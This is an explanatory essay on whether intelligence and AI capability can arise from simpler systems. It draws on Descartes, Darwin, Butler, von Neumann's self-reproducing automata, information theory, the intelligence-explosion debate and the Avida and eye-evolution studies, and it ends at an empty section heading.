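# Whether intelligence can descend from simpler systems, and what evolution tells us about the growth of AI capability

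## What it means for a capable system to descend from a simpler one

In biology, descent is the line of parents and offspring that links an organism to its ancestors. The word also applies to artificial systems. One system descends from another when the earlier one led to the later one through inheritance, enlargement, training or design. Human beings descend from single-celled organisms, and today's language models (AI systems that read and write text) descend from smaller models that could do much less. A system's capability is what it can do, measured by the range and difficulty of the tasks it completes. A precursor is an earlier and simpler system, structure or skill that contributed to a later one.

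People who forecast AI rely on such histories. Some argue, for instance, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. The strength of an argument like that depends on exactly what people mean when they say that the greater came from the lesser. Many careful people once thought that idea absurd.

### The intuition that the lesser cannot produce the greater

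In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes thought it evident that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, since the effect could get its reality only from the cause. Philosophers call this the causal adequacy principle. He inferred from it that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. In his example, only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can make a cold thing hot. One of his proofs of God relied on the principle. He found in himself the idea of an infinite being, judged himself too limited to be its source, and concluded that an infinite being must exist.

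Whether the principle forbids intelligence to arise from simpler things depends on two qualifications in his wording. One is that a cause may contain a property "eminently", meaning in some higher form. If two cold sticks grow hot when someone rubs them together, a defender can answer that the motion contained the heat in a higher form, but a principle that allows this answer excludes little. The other qualification is that he speaks of the *total* cause. If the total cause of a clever animal is its parents, the principle implies that no lineage can ever improve, which is false. If the total cause includes every environment in which its ancestors lived and died, the principle may well be true, and it allows intelligence to descend from simpler things.

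Descartes noticed that his knowledge was growing little by little, and asked whether it might grow until he had all the perfections of God. He answered that gradual growth never reaches actual infinity. That may be right about God, but it sets no limit on how far a finite ability can grow.

The intuition returned two centuries later, in the early 1840s, in Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language of computing, discusses her caution alongside a similar remark by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1887 and the mathematician Alan Turing's reply in 1950. Turing suggested that we can order a computer to be original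 if we program it to produce answers that we cannot predict.

Lovelace's example gives Turing some support. In the same notes, she showed that twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute the sequence of Bernoulli numbers, one after another, for as long as the engine ran. Whoever prepared the cards would know the rule but not the later numbers. So her phrase "whatever we know how to order" includes results that nobody has seen. The only limit her remark still sets is that a person has to supply the procedure.

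### Darwin's answer, and Butler's

According to *Teleonomy*, a paper on the idea of purpose in biology, the theologian William Paley held that only an intelligent creator could explain the apparent design of living things. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied another cause, natural selection. Organisms differ from one another, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect who survives and reproduces, so the useful ones become more common. Small advantages compound over generations. If a variant leaves one per cent more offspring than its rival in every generation, its numbers relative to the rival's grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations.

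In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Dennett quotes an outraged critic of Darwin, whom he identifies as MacKenzie, writing in 1868. (Library catalogues list an 1867 book, *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, under Robert Mackenzie Beverley, who is probably the same man.) MacKenzie complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". Darwin's theory implied, he wrote, that a flawless machine could come into being although its maker had no idea how to build one. Dennett accepts this description and finds nothing absurd in it. He draws a parallel with Turing's idea that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

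Pigeon breeding shows why MacKenzie's sentence is less absurd than he thought. Darwin described fantail pigeons with thirty or even forty tail feathers, instead of the twelve or fourteen normal in the pigeon family. Breeders didn't need to know how a body builds a feather. They only had to breed from the birds closest to what they wanted, for many generations. Breeders still have a preference, so this is not yet Absolute Ignorance. Natural selection works without even that preference, because survival and reproduction determine which traits are passed on.

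*An old refutation of Darwin* (2010) reposts a hostile 1861 review that includes the pigeon passage. The anonymous reviewer had a better objection than MacKenzie's. He granted that offspring vary, but argued that a fantail is still a pigeon and that Darwin, to prove his case, should have produced a real novelty, such as wings springing from the shoulders of a lion. How far small changes can add up is a fair factual question, but a winged lion is the wrong test. Darwin claimed that selection accumulates slight individual differences, so a winged cub born to wingless parents would have counted against him.

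Biologists often picture this accumulation with a fitness landscape, a map of possible designs in which similar designs lie close together and height represents reproductive success. Selection tends to move a population uphill in small steps. A population can therefore get stuck on a low hill, even if there is a much higher one across a valley, because every small step from the top leads down.

Samuel Butler, a young English writer living in New Zealand, applied the idea to machines almost at once. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about machine evolution, he obtained the *Origin* shortly after arriving and published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, in 1862. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the same paper signed Cellarius, Butler traced all machinery back to the lever. He proposed that usefulness to people does for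 machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He wrote that the watch developed from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century and, though much smaller, is not a deterioration from them. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler's letter is at least half satire, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine. But it contains a serious difficulty, which is that his machines could not reproduce without people. He observed that machinery was already helping to make machinery, but he could hardly imagine how machines would ever do it all themselves. Whether a machine could build another more complex than itself remained an open question until the mathematician John von Neumann took it up in the 1940s.

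### How engineers produce a modern AI system

Butler's clockmakers understood each wheel they cut, but the engineers of current AI systems are in one respect closer to pigeon breeders. Most of these systems are neural networks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes a neural network as many simple, similar, connected units, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. The engineers choose a measure of error, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

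Gradient descent works by slopes. For each parameter, the computer calculates how the error would change if the parameter rose a little, and then moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

new value = old value − step size × slope

Suppose a system has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, and w moves to 1.08. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the error is zero. Training a large network adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way, but the error has no such simple formula.

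A language model's first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a text. Erden points out that this needs no human labels, since the next word in the text is the right answer. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each (say, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing), and the training procedure makes the rewarded kinds of action more likely.

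This changes how much of Lovelace's remark still holds. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* quotes the theorist Luciana Parisi, who calls machine learning the inverse of programming because people specify the output they want and the computer searches for an algorithm that produces it. Engineers still order the search, but they don't need to know the method it finds. Erden defends something close to Lovelace's position on other grounds, arguing that no model, however large, can learn from data missing from its training set. This argument applies most strongly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the system's own attempts add new data, and the reward separates the good attempts from the bad.

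Researchers count the arithmetic operations that all of this takes. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and researchers use it to measure total computation. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for one day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Four kinds of descent

Darwin's pigeons and Butler's watch both descend from something simpler, but in very different ways, and AI adds two more ways. For each of the four, it helps to ask what passes from the earlier system to the later one and where the improvement comes from.

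The pigeons are an example of inheritance with variation. Each bird receives a slightly altered copy of what its parents had, and the improvement comes from selecting among these copies. No generation needs to contain a plan for a later one.

In enlargement, developers keep a system's design and make it bigger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had nearly the same design as GPT-2 (2019), but more than a hundred times as many parameters. GPT-3 largely inherited GPT-2's design and training method, but learned its parameter values from scratch. It improved on GPT-2 because it had more parameters and was trained on more text with more computation.

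When one system trains another, the earlier system supplies examples or judgements. To train InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used a model with 6 billion parameters to score the answers of a model with 175 billion, and those scores guided the larger model's training. The smaller model had learned from human ratings. A system that supplies judgements does not need to be able to do what the later system does, provided it can tell better answers from worse.

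The watch descended from the clock through deliberate design. A clockmaker studied existing clocks, understood why they worked, and designed something that no clock contained. Because a designer works from knowledge of the precursor, the successor can differ from it in many parts at once. A designer can therefore cross a fitness valley, a range of intermediate forms that work less well, which would stop an evolving population.

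Real AI systems combine these kinds of descent. A company may enlarge last year's design, deliberately change parts of it, and use last year's model to grade the new one. Biological comparisons therefore need care, because a fact about one kind of descent may not hold for another. For example, inheritance with variation is slow, but we can infer little from that about how long a designer will take.

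### Possible, affordable, fast

"Intelligence can come from simpler things" may mean any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Human beings descended from simpler organisms, and one clear instance is enough to show that intelligence can arise this way. Evolution had a planet full of organisms and billions of years, so its success does not by itself show that people could reach the same result with the computation, data, money and time they have. Evidence that the process will be fast or sudden has to come from rates of change, because a capability can be achievable with those resources and still take a century of steady work.

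Butler's watch is good evidence that complicated machines can come from simple ones, and he was right that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants. But he went directly from there to the supremacy of machines, which he called "simply a question of time". He did not estimate what this would require or how long it would take, and growth in the size and power of steam engines is weak evidence about intelligence.

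### Traceable and predictable

A capability is traceable if people can identify its precursors afterwards, and predictable only if someone could have forecast it from those precursors beforehand.

Few traits have a better documented origin than the mammalian middle ear, yet an anatomist who had only the ancestral jaw to study would have had no good reason to predict it. In the early relatives of mammals, two bones formed the hinge of the jaw. In mammals, the same two bones, called the hammer and the anvil, carry sound in the middle ear. Fossils record the change in stages, and in a mammal's embryo the hammer still starts growing attached to the cartilage of the lower jaw. Lizards and birds descend from animals with the same two bones in the same place, but they still use them to hinge the jaw.

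In AI, too, an ability that surprises everyone may still have developed from simpler ones by steps that researchers can later recover. Finding the precursors of a new ability in an older model does not show that anyone could have predicted that ability.

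## Whether a machine can make something more complex than itself

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann discussed two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. Any machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product and equipment to follow it, so complexity should fall at every step from maker to product. Von Neumann remarked that anyone can come to see it either way within a minute.

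Biologists knew too little about cells to settle the matter, so he designed a machine on paper, where he could know every part.

### The machine and its tape

The machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. Some carry signals. Others serve as rigid girders, contract like muscles, or weld and cut connections. The choice of parts is partly a matter of judgement. If a part were already as capable as a living organism, there would be nothing left to explain, and if the parts were single atoms, the designer would have to deal with too much chemistry.

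Some of these parts form a tape, a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0. Any machine X has a tape, written φ(X), that lists the steps for building it. The self-reproducing machine has three components:

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any tape and turns it into two identical tapes.
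- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, then ties the products together and cuts them loose.

When the machine is given a tape that describes A + B + C, the controller first starts the copier, which produces two tapes. Then it starts the constructor, which uses up one of them to build a second A + B + C. Finally, it attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent had at the start. The parent has no tape left and can't reproduce again, but Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that it could if the copier made three tapes instead of two.

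The whole machine can reproduce itself, but none of its three components can do so alone. The controller can do little more than switch things on, tie and cut.

### How the design avoids an infinite regress

A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems impossible. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's tape avoids this problem because it describes only A + B + C, not itself. The offspring gets its tape from the copier, which duplicates the marks without interpreting them. So the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. The same trick works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will reproduce all of it, including the quoted part: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time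 in quotation marks:"*.

The definitions aren't circular either. In an earlier lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), von Neumann pointed out that the machine exists before anyone writes its tape, and that adding the tape doesn't change the machine it describes.

Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, compares the two uses of the tape to how ribosomes translate genetic text into proteins and how enzymes called polymerases duplicate DNA. Von Neumann devised his scheme several years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. But he expected the comparison to fail at one point, because he thought a gene probably contains only general cues and not a complete description of the organism.

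### How the offspring can be more complex

So far the machine has only made something as complex as itself. To have it make something more complex, von Neumann added a fourth component, D, which can be any machine and plays no part in reproduction. Given a tape describing A + B + C + D, the machine produces D along with a copy of itself.

Suppose a random accident changes one element. If the accident hits the working machinery of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. If it hits the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the machine builds a defective offspring, which will probably be sterile. But if it hits the description of D, the offspring carries a modified component, D′, and passes the modified tape on to its own offspring. D′ can be larger or more elaborate than D. The same constructor can still build it, because it follows a long tape the same way as a short one.

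*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on why this matters for biology. To get from simple organisms to complex ones, evolution only has to modify and extend the instructions, not redesign the basic chemistry of the cell.

### The threshold, and the missing definition

Von Neumann concluded that both of his starting observations were right, but applied to machines of different sizes. A small machine has no room for a general constructor, a copier and a controller, so it can only make things simpler than itself, as a press makes washers. Above some minimum size, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more complex, and the process can become what he called "explosive".

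He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. The only design he worked out in detail runs on a grid of squares instead of using floating parts. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody got even a simplified version running on a computer until 1995. This figure neither confirms nor refutes his guess, because a square is not equivalent to a floating part.

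Von Neumann's threshold is the minimum size at which a machine can inherit changes and build new things as well as copy itself, and Rocha stresses that this had been von Neumann's aim all along. Systems below the threshold can still copy themselves. Crystals copy their own pattern as they grow, and in 1984 Christopher Langton, a pioneer of artificial life, designed a loop of 86 squares that reproduces on a grid but can't build anything else.

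Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, made the same point in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), and added that von Neumann never formalised "complexity". Von Neumann acknowledged this, calling the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He explained it as how involved an object's purposeful operations are, which is close to capability. But he estimated the threshold by counting parts, even though a large heap of scrap has many parts and can do nothing. In the manuscript he began in 1952, he promised positive answers on construction and self-reproduction, but wrote that the question of whether machines could evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones first needed a clearer formulation.

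Von Neumann established that no law of logic requires a machine's product to be simpler than the machine. On McMullin's reading, von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine also shows that a path of changes to the instruction tape can lead from simple machines to much more complex ones. It doesn't show that a lineage will follow that path, or that the machines along it will be good enough to survive. The design also leaves out fuel, repair and the origin of the first machine.

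### What information theory rules out

A critic can accept this and still object that the longer tape had to come from somewhere. Von Neumann agreed, saying in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that nobody should be surprised when a machine builds something larger than itself, because the extra complexity is already in the longer instructions. Two theorems make the objection precise.

The data processing inequality concerns information about something. Suppose that a thermometer gives a rough reading of the temperature outside, and that someone in a closed room writes a report from the reading alone. However cleverly they work, the report can't contain more information about the temperature than the reading did. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

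I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality applies to one chain with no other inputs. A second thermometer is outside the chain, and so is opening the window.

The other theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed computer. If a procedure f turns x into f(x), then

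K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + constant

The proof joins a program that prints x to a program for f, using a little fixed code. The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than that. In von Neumann's machine, f is the constructor and x is the tape. The offspring can therefore be far more complex than the constructor, but not more complex than the constructor and tape together.

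This limit on K does not limit capability. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, close to the highest possible for a string of that length, yet they are useless. Perfect play at chess has a very low K, because the rules fit on a few pages and a short program could follow every line of play to its end and always choose the best move. The program would need far more time than anyone has, but K does not count running time. So under the theorem, a few pages of rules can still generate a chess player better than any human being.

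### Dembski's conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, argued in *No Free Lunch* (2002) that natural processes can't generate the kind of information found in living things. He and the engineer Robert Marks made the argument most clearly in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009).

William Dembski and Robert Marks compare a blind search with an assisted one. If a blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting the target, the problem has a difficulty of 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An assisted search that succeeds half the time leaves only 1 bit of difficulty, and they call the other 9 bits "active information". The chance of finding such a good search by picking one at random from all possible searches is at most 1 in 512, a difficulty of at least 9 bits. So finding the good search adds at least as much difficulty as using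 it removes. Dembski concludes that the success of evolution requires information from an intelligent source.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if evolution's search came out of such a lottery. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this criticism of the 2002 book in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007). Averaged over all possible fitness landscapes, no search beats blind guessing. But in almost all of those landscapes, neighbouring designs have unrelated fitness. In the real world, an organism that differs from its parent by one letter of DNA usually survives about as well as the parent. The biologist Joe Felsenstein made a similar reply in *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007). Both replies work equally well against the later version.

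A defender can still say that the smoothness of real fitness landscapes is itself information, and ask where it came from. That is a fair question about why the laws of physics are orderly. But a defender who asks it concedes that in an orderly world, selection can move information from the environment into genomes, which is all that descent from simpler systems requires.

### How fast selection can add information

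When a predator catches the slower half of a population, the survivors' genes carry information about the predator that the previous generation's genes did not. Random mutation produced the variation, and the environment determined which variants survived.

The physicist David MacKay estimated how fast a population gains information through selection in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G positions, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. Parents produce twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half live. The population gains about one bit per generation if it reproduces asexually, and on the order of √G bits if it reproduces sexually.

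An asexual lineage gains at most one bit of information from selection per generation, because each survivor has passed a single yes-or-no test, whether it was in the better half. A sexual animal has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and each of them passed its own test. Recombination can bring together favorable variants from many genomes in one. It also produces a wide spread of offspring without a high mutation rate, which helps because most mutations in a good genome are harmful.

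Take a genome of 10,000 positions, half of them right at the start. In a large sexual population, MacKay's formula gives an initial gain of

0.62 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 10,000) ≈ 31 right positions per generation

That amounts to about 62 bits, because turning a random genome into a perfect one takes 10,000 bits and only 5,000 corrections, or two bits per correction. The gain shrinks as the population runs out of variation. All the positions are right after about 250 generations, whereas an asexual population would need thousands.

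The model's assumptions strongly favour sex. Each position helps or harms independently of the others, and the best genome never changes, whereas real genes interact and environments change. The one-bit figure also depends on the number of offspring, since a fish that lays a million eggs allows much stronger selection. Still, the estimate answers the objection that selection can't add information, and it shows that selection is a slow way to learn. An animal's death doesn't show which of its genes was at fault, while gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter.

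### Information that takes work to use

The chess example suggests that capability can also grow without new information from outside. The product of two prime numbers, each a thousand digits long, completely determines both primes, so someone who has the product already has practically all the information in the primes, in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense. But no known method can recover the primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Someone who did the computation would gain an ability, such as reading messages encrypted with that product, even though they would gain no information in the sense either theorem uses.

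*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure, called epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. The observer must describe the data using a program that runs within a fixed time limit, plus the extra bits needed to correct the program's predictions. The data's epiplexity is the length of the program in the best such description. The corrections are the part of the data that still looks random within the time limit.

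A string of zeros has little epiplexity and little apparent randomness, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator (a short program whose results look like coin tosses) has almost no epiplexity but a great deal of apparent randomness, although an observer with unlimited time could reduce it to a few lines of code. Records of expert chess games contain much that a limited observer can learn. The rules are enough for an observer with unlimited time, but a limited observer can't search every line of play from them, so it needs shortcuts, such as knowing which positions are usually strong. A program full of these shortcuts is longer than the rules. In this way, computation can create learnable structure from a simple source.

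Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the way a neural network's error falls during training, so their estimate depends on the network and the computing budget. Epiplexity also includes learnable structure that may be useless for a given task. But it fits real learners better than K does, because every animal and AI system has limited time.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied the theory of control, put the question in its most familiar form in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He answered that it can, provided it can use information from its own experience. An editor's introduction printed with Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) explains that the true designer of such a machine is its builder and the environment it learns from, taken together. Descartes's principle allows a similar answer,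 because it applied only to the total cause.

Ashby's 1956 paper responds to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compares the critic to a medieval engineer who knows that no lever gives out more work than a man puts in, and concludes that no machine could ever multiply a man's power. But a stoker multiplies his power when he shovels coal into a furnace, because he uses a little energy to release a lot, without violating the conservation of energy.

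Ashby thought that selection could also work in two stages. Someone who knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. That choice leads a secretary to pick Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a much larger selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can choose the test that a good answer must pass and leave a machine to find the answer.

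Ashby had built a small example, the homeostat, which consisted of four connected boxes with a needle on each. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its own settings, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that he had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped when it found a stable combination. Ashby had not known in advance which ones would work.

Random trial is enough for 300,000 combinations, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the size of the problem. Ashby calculated that a thirteen-symbol equation, written with fifty possible symbols, is one of about 2⁷³ possibilities. A machine testing a million a second would need about 300 million years to try them all. His argument therefore shows that a machine can outdo its designer, but leaves open whether the search is practical. For board games, it soon was. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of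 IBM reported that his draughts program could learn to play better than he did.

### The bootstrap fallacy

A program can outplay its designer at one game without being capable of open-ended improvement. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the view, then common among AI researchers, that no machine could go on improving itself without limit. These researchers called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy", and their evidence was fifty years of learning programs that started well and then stalled. The best known were AM, which proposed new mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall thought these two had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but they also stalled.

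Hall asked whether there is a level of learning ability, which he called universality, above which a system can improve itself indefinitely. It would be the mental counterpart of von Neumann's threshold, which Hall calls the complexity barrier. He cautioned that even if people can build an AI as intelligent as a person, and that AI can build another, it doesn't follow that either can build something better.

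He offers animals as a counterexample to universality. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Another argument is that a system needs bias to learn quickly. It has to assume a lot about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

On the other side, Hall points out that evolution faced the same difficulty as AM, since each new structure enlarges the space of possibilities to search. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. Hall finds the example of science most persuasive. Any one scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and can get stuck in a mistaken view, but the scientific community replaces its members and drops their errors, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can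 build a community of such machines.

He concludes that the universality hypothesis is true, which is more than his evidence supports. A few centuries of scientific progress show that scientists have not reached a ceiling yet, but they can't show that none exists. To show that intelligence can descend from simpler systems, however, it is enough that a community has repeatedly produced knowledge and tools that none of its members could have produced alone.

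Hall also expected improvement to be slow at first, because it would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He reasoned partly that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That forecast turned out to be wrong, since programming was one of the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well, but his point about needing a community doesn't depend on that forecast.

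### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. He presented this as an empirical fact because billions of people have lived and none has done it. He allowed that civilisation as a whole may eventually build superhuman AI, but he thought a single such AI would be no more able than a person to design an intelligence greater than itself.

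The record is weaker evidence than the number of people makes it seem, because hardly any of those billions tried, and almost all of them died before there were computers. The same reasoning in 1900 would have led to the false conclusion that nobody could build an aeroplane.

Chollet also argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, citing the theorem that no method beats blind guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *A Reply to François Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that this average is irrelevant because the real world is highly ordered. Häggström gave Dembski the same answer about genomes. Yudkowsky added that human brains work much better than those of other primates across a very wide range of environments, including many that played no part in our evolution.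 People can even function on the Moon, because enough of what they learned on Earth still holds there.

Yudkowsky's reply removes the theoretical obstacle, but it doesn't show that any particular system can design a better one. Chollet may also be right that great inventions depend on civilisation more than on single brains. Hall started from much the same observation but drew the opposite conclusion, because machines can form communities too. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI system, and each copy can use the written knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. The copies could work together on designing a better system, even if no mind can design its superior alone.

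## How selection builds complex abilities out of simple ones

Natural selection produced eyes and brains without a designer or a community of researchers, by keeping partial successes and building on them. Biologists call this cumulative selection.

### What it is worth to keep partial successes

*The intellectual vacuity of mathematical arguments against evolution* (2022), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse on two ways of getting 100 heads from 100 coins. The first is to keep throwing all the coins together until every one lands heads on the same throw. That takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ throws on average, which at one throw a second is roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. The second is to leave the heads on the table and throw only the tails again. About half of the remaining coins land heads each round,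 so this takes about eight rounds.

The coins make selection look faster than it is, because a person can check each one separately. At the one bit per generation that MacKay calculated for asexual populations, the same result would take about a hundred generations, which is still a tiny fraction of 10³⁰.

The example also assumes that each head is worth keeping. If 99 heads were no more useful than none, nobody would have a reason to keep them, and getting all 100 would again take 10³⁰ throws. So whether selection can build a complex organ depends largely on whether incomplete versions of it are useful.

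### How long an eye takes

Darwin admitted that the eye was a difficult case for his theory. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated an upper limit on the number of generations this would take.

Their model starts with a flat patch of tissue, in which light-sensitive cells lie between a protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. A flat patch registers light and dark but gives little information about direction. If the patch sinks into a pit, light from the left and light from the right reach different cells. A narrower opening sharpens the image, as in a pinhole camera. Denser protein in the opening then bends the light and eventually forms a lens.

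Nilsson and Pelger divided this sequence into 1,829 steps, each a 1 per cent change in a length, a width or the density of protein. Multiplied together, the steps amount to a change of about 80 million-fold (1.01¹⁸²⁹).

Next they estimated how far selection would move such a measurement in one generation. They assumed that individuals typically differ from the average by 1 per cent, that half of this variation is heritable, and that selection is weak, with a strength of 0.01 on the scale breeders use. The change per generation is the product of the three numbers:

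0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005 per cent

At that rate, the number of generations n satisfies 1.00005ⁿ ≈ 80 million, so n is about 364,000. Many small aquatic animals have one generation a year, so the sequence would take a few hundred thousand years.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, though people often call it a simulation. They worked out a sequence of changes that each improve the image, and assumed that selection always favours a better image, but they did not simulate any animals. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the model's assumptions, and its preliminary analyses support the original estimate of how long an eye takes to evolve. That estimate leaves a lot of room for error. If selection were a hundred times less effective, the eye would take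 about 36 million generations, while animals have had complex eyes for more than 500 million years.

A more serious complaint is that the model begins with light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain that use the image. The science writer Stephen Buranyi argued in the *Guardian* that the usual account of the eye takes its components for granted and doesn't explain how they came to fit together. Jerry Coyne's *A misguided article on why the theory of evolution is obsolete* (2022), published on Why Evolution Is True, replies that even microorganisms have light-sensitive pigments, and that living species have eyes at each of the proposed stages. The living examples are good evidence that the intermediate forms are useful, but Coyne accepts that they don't establish the order in which those forms appeared.

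### The Avida experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) recorded every ancestor in the evolution of a complex ability, which nobody can do for an eye. They used Avida, a software world in which programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time.

Each population started as 3,600 copies of one hand-written ancestor. The ancestor's genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors randomly changed, added or removed instructions, about once for every four or five offspring.

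The ancestor could not do any logic. An organism that evolved a logic function received extra processor time, which let it copy itself faster. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The easiest doubled an organism's processor time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The organisms' only logical instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

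After roughly 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then ran another 50 populations, rewarding only EQU. None of them evolved it, although these populations produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). With 26 possible instructions at each position, there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ genomes of the ancestor's length, so random search would almost certainly not have found EQU.

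No particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tested ten populations in each of 36 further environments, where they withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, including at least one in every environment.

Lenski and colleagues chose a complex function that organisms could build from simpler functions that were also rewarded. A critic might say this choice rigged the experiment, but the researchers correctly answer that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. The experiment shows that selection can build a complex ability where useful intermediate steps exist, but not how often they exist in nature. Engineers who train an AI system by reward have a similar problem. If they reward only complete success on a hard task, training can't improve the system until it succeeds by luck.

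### Steps that did harm

In one population, the researchers traced the whole line of descent. EQU appeared at step 111, counting as steps only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

The mutation just before EQU was among the most harmful in the line. It destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. But the next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of those EQU depended on it.

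So precursors don't have to be improvements at the time, although a lineage can't survive many steps as harmful as that one. They can also be easy to miss. In 19 of the 23 populations, the first organism that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. Anyone who saw only those two organisms would think the ability had arisen without precursors. But in the population that the researchers traced, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

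Researchers could therefore trace the ability, but its route was hard to predict. EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear, and each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. After seeing a few runs, someone could have predicted that EQU would evolve in a good share of the others, but not when or through which functions.

### Old parts in new uses

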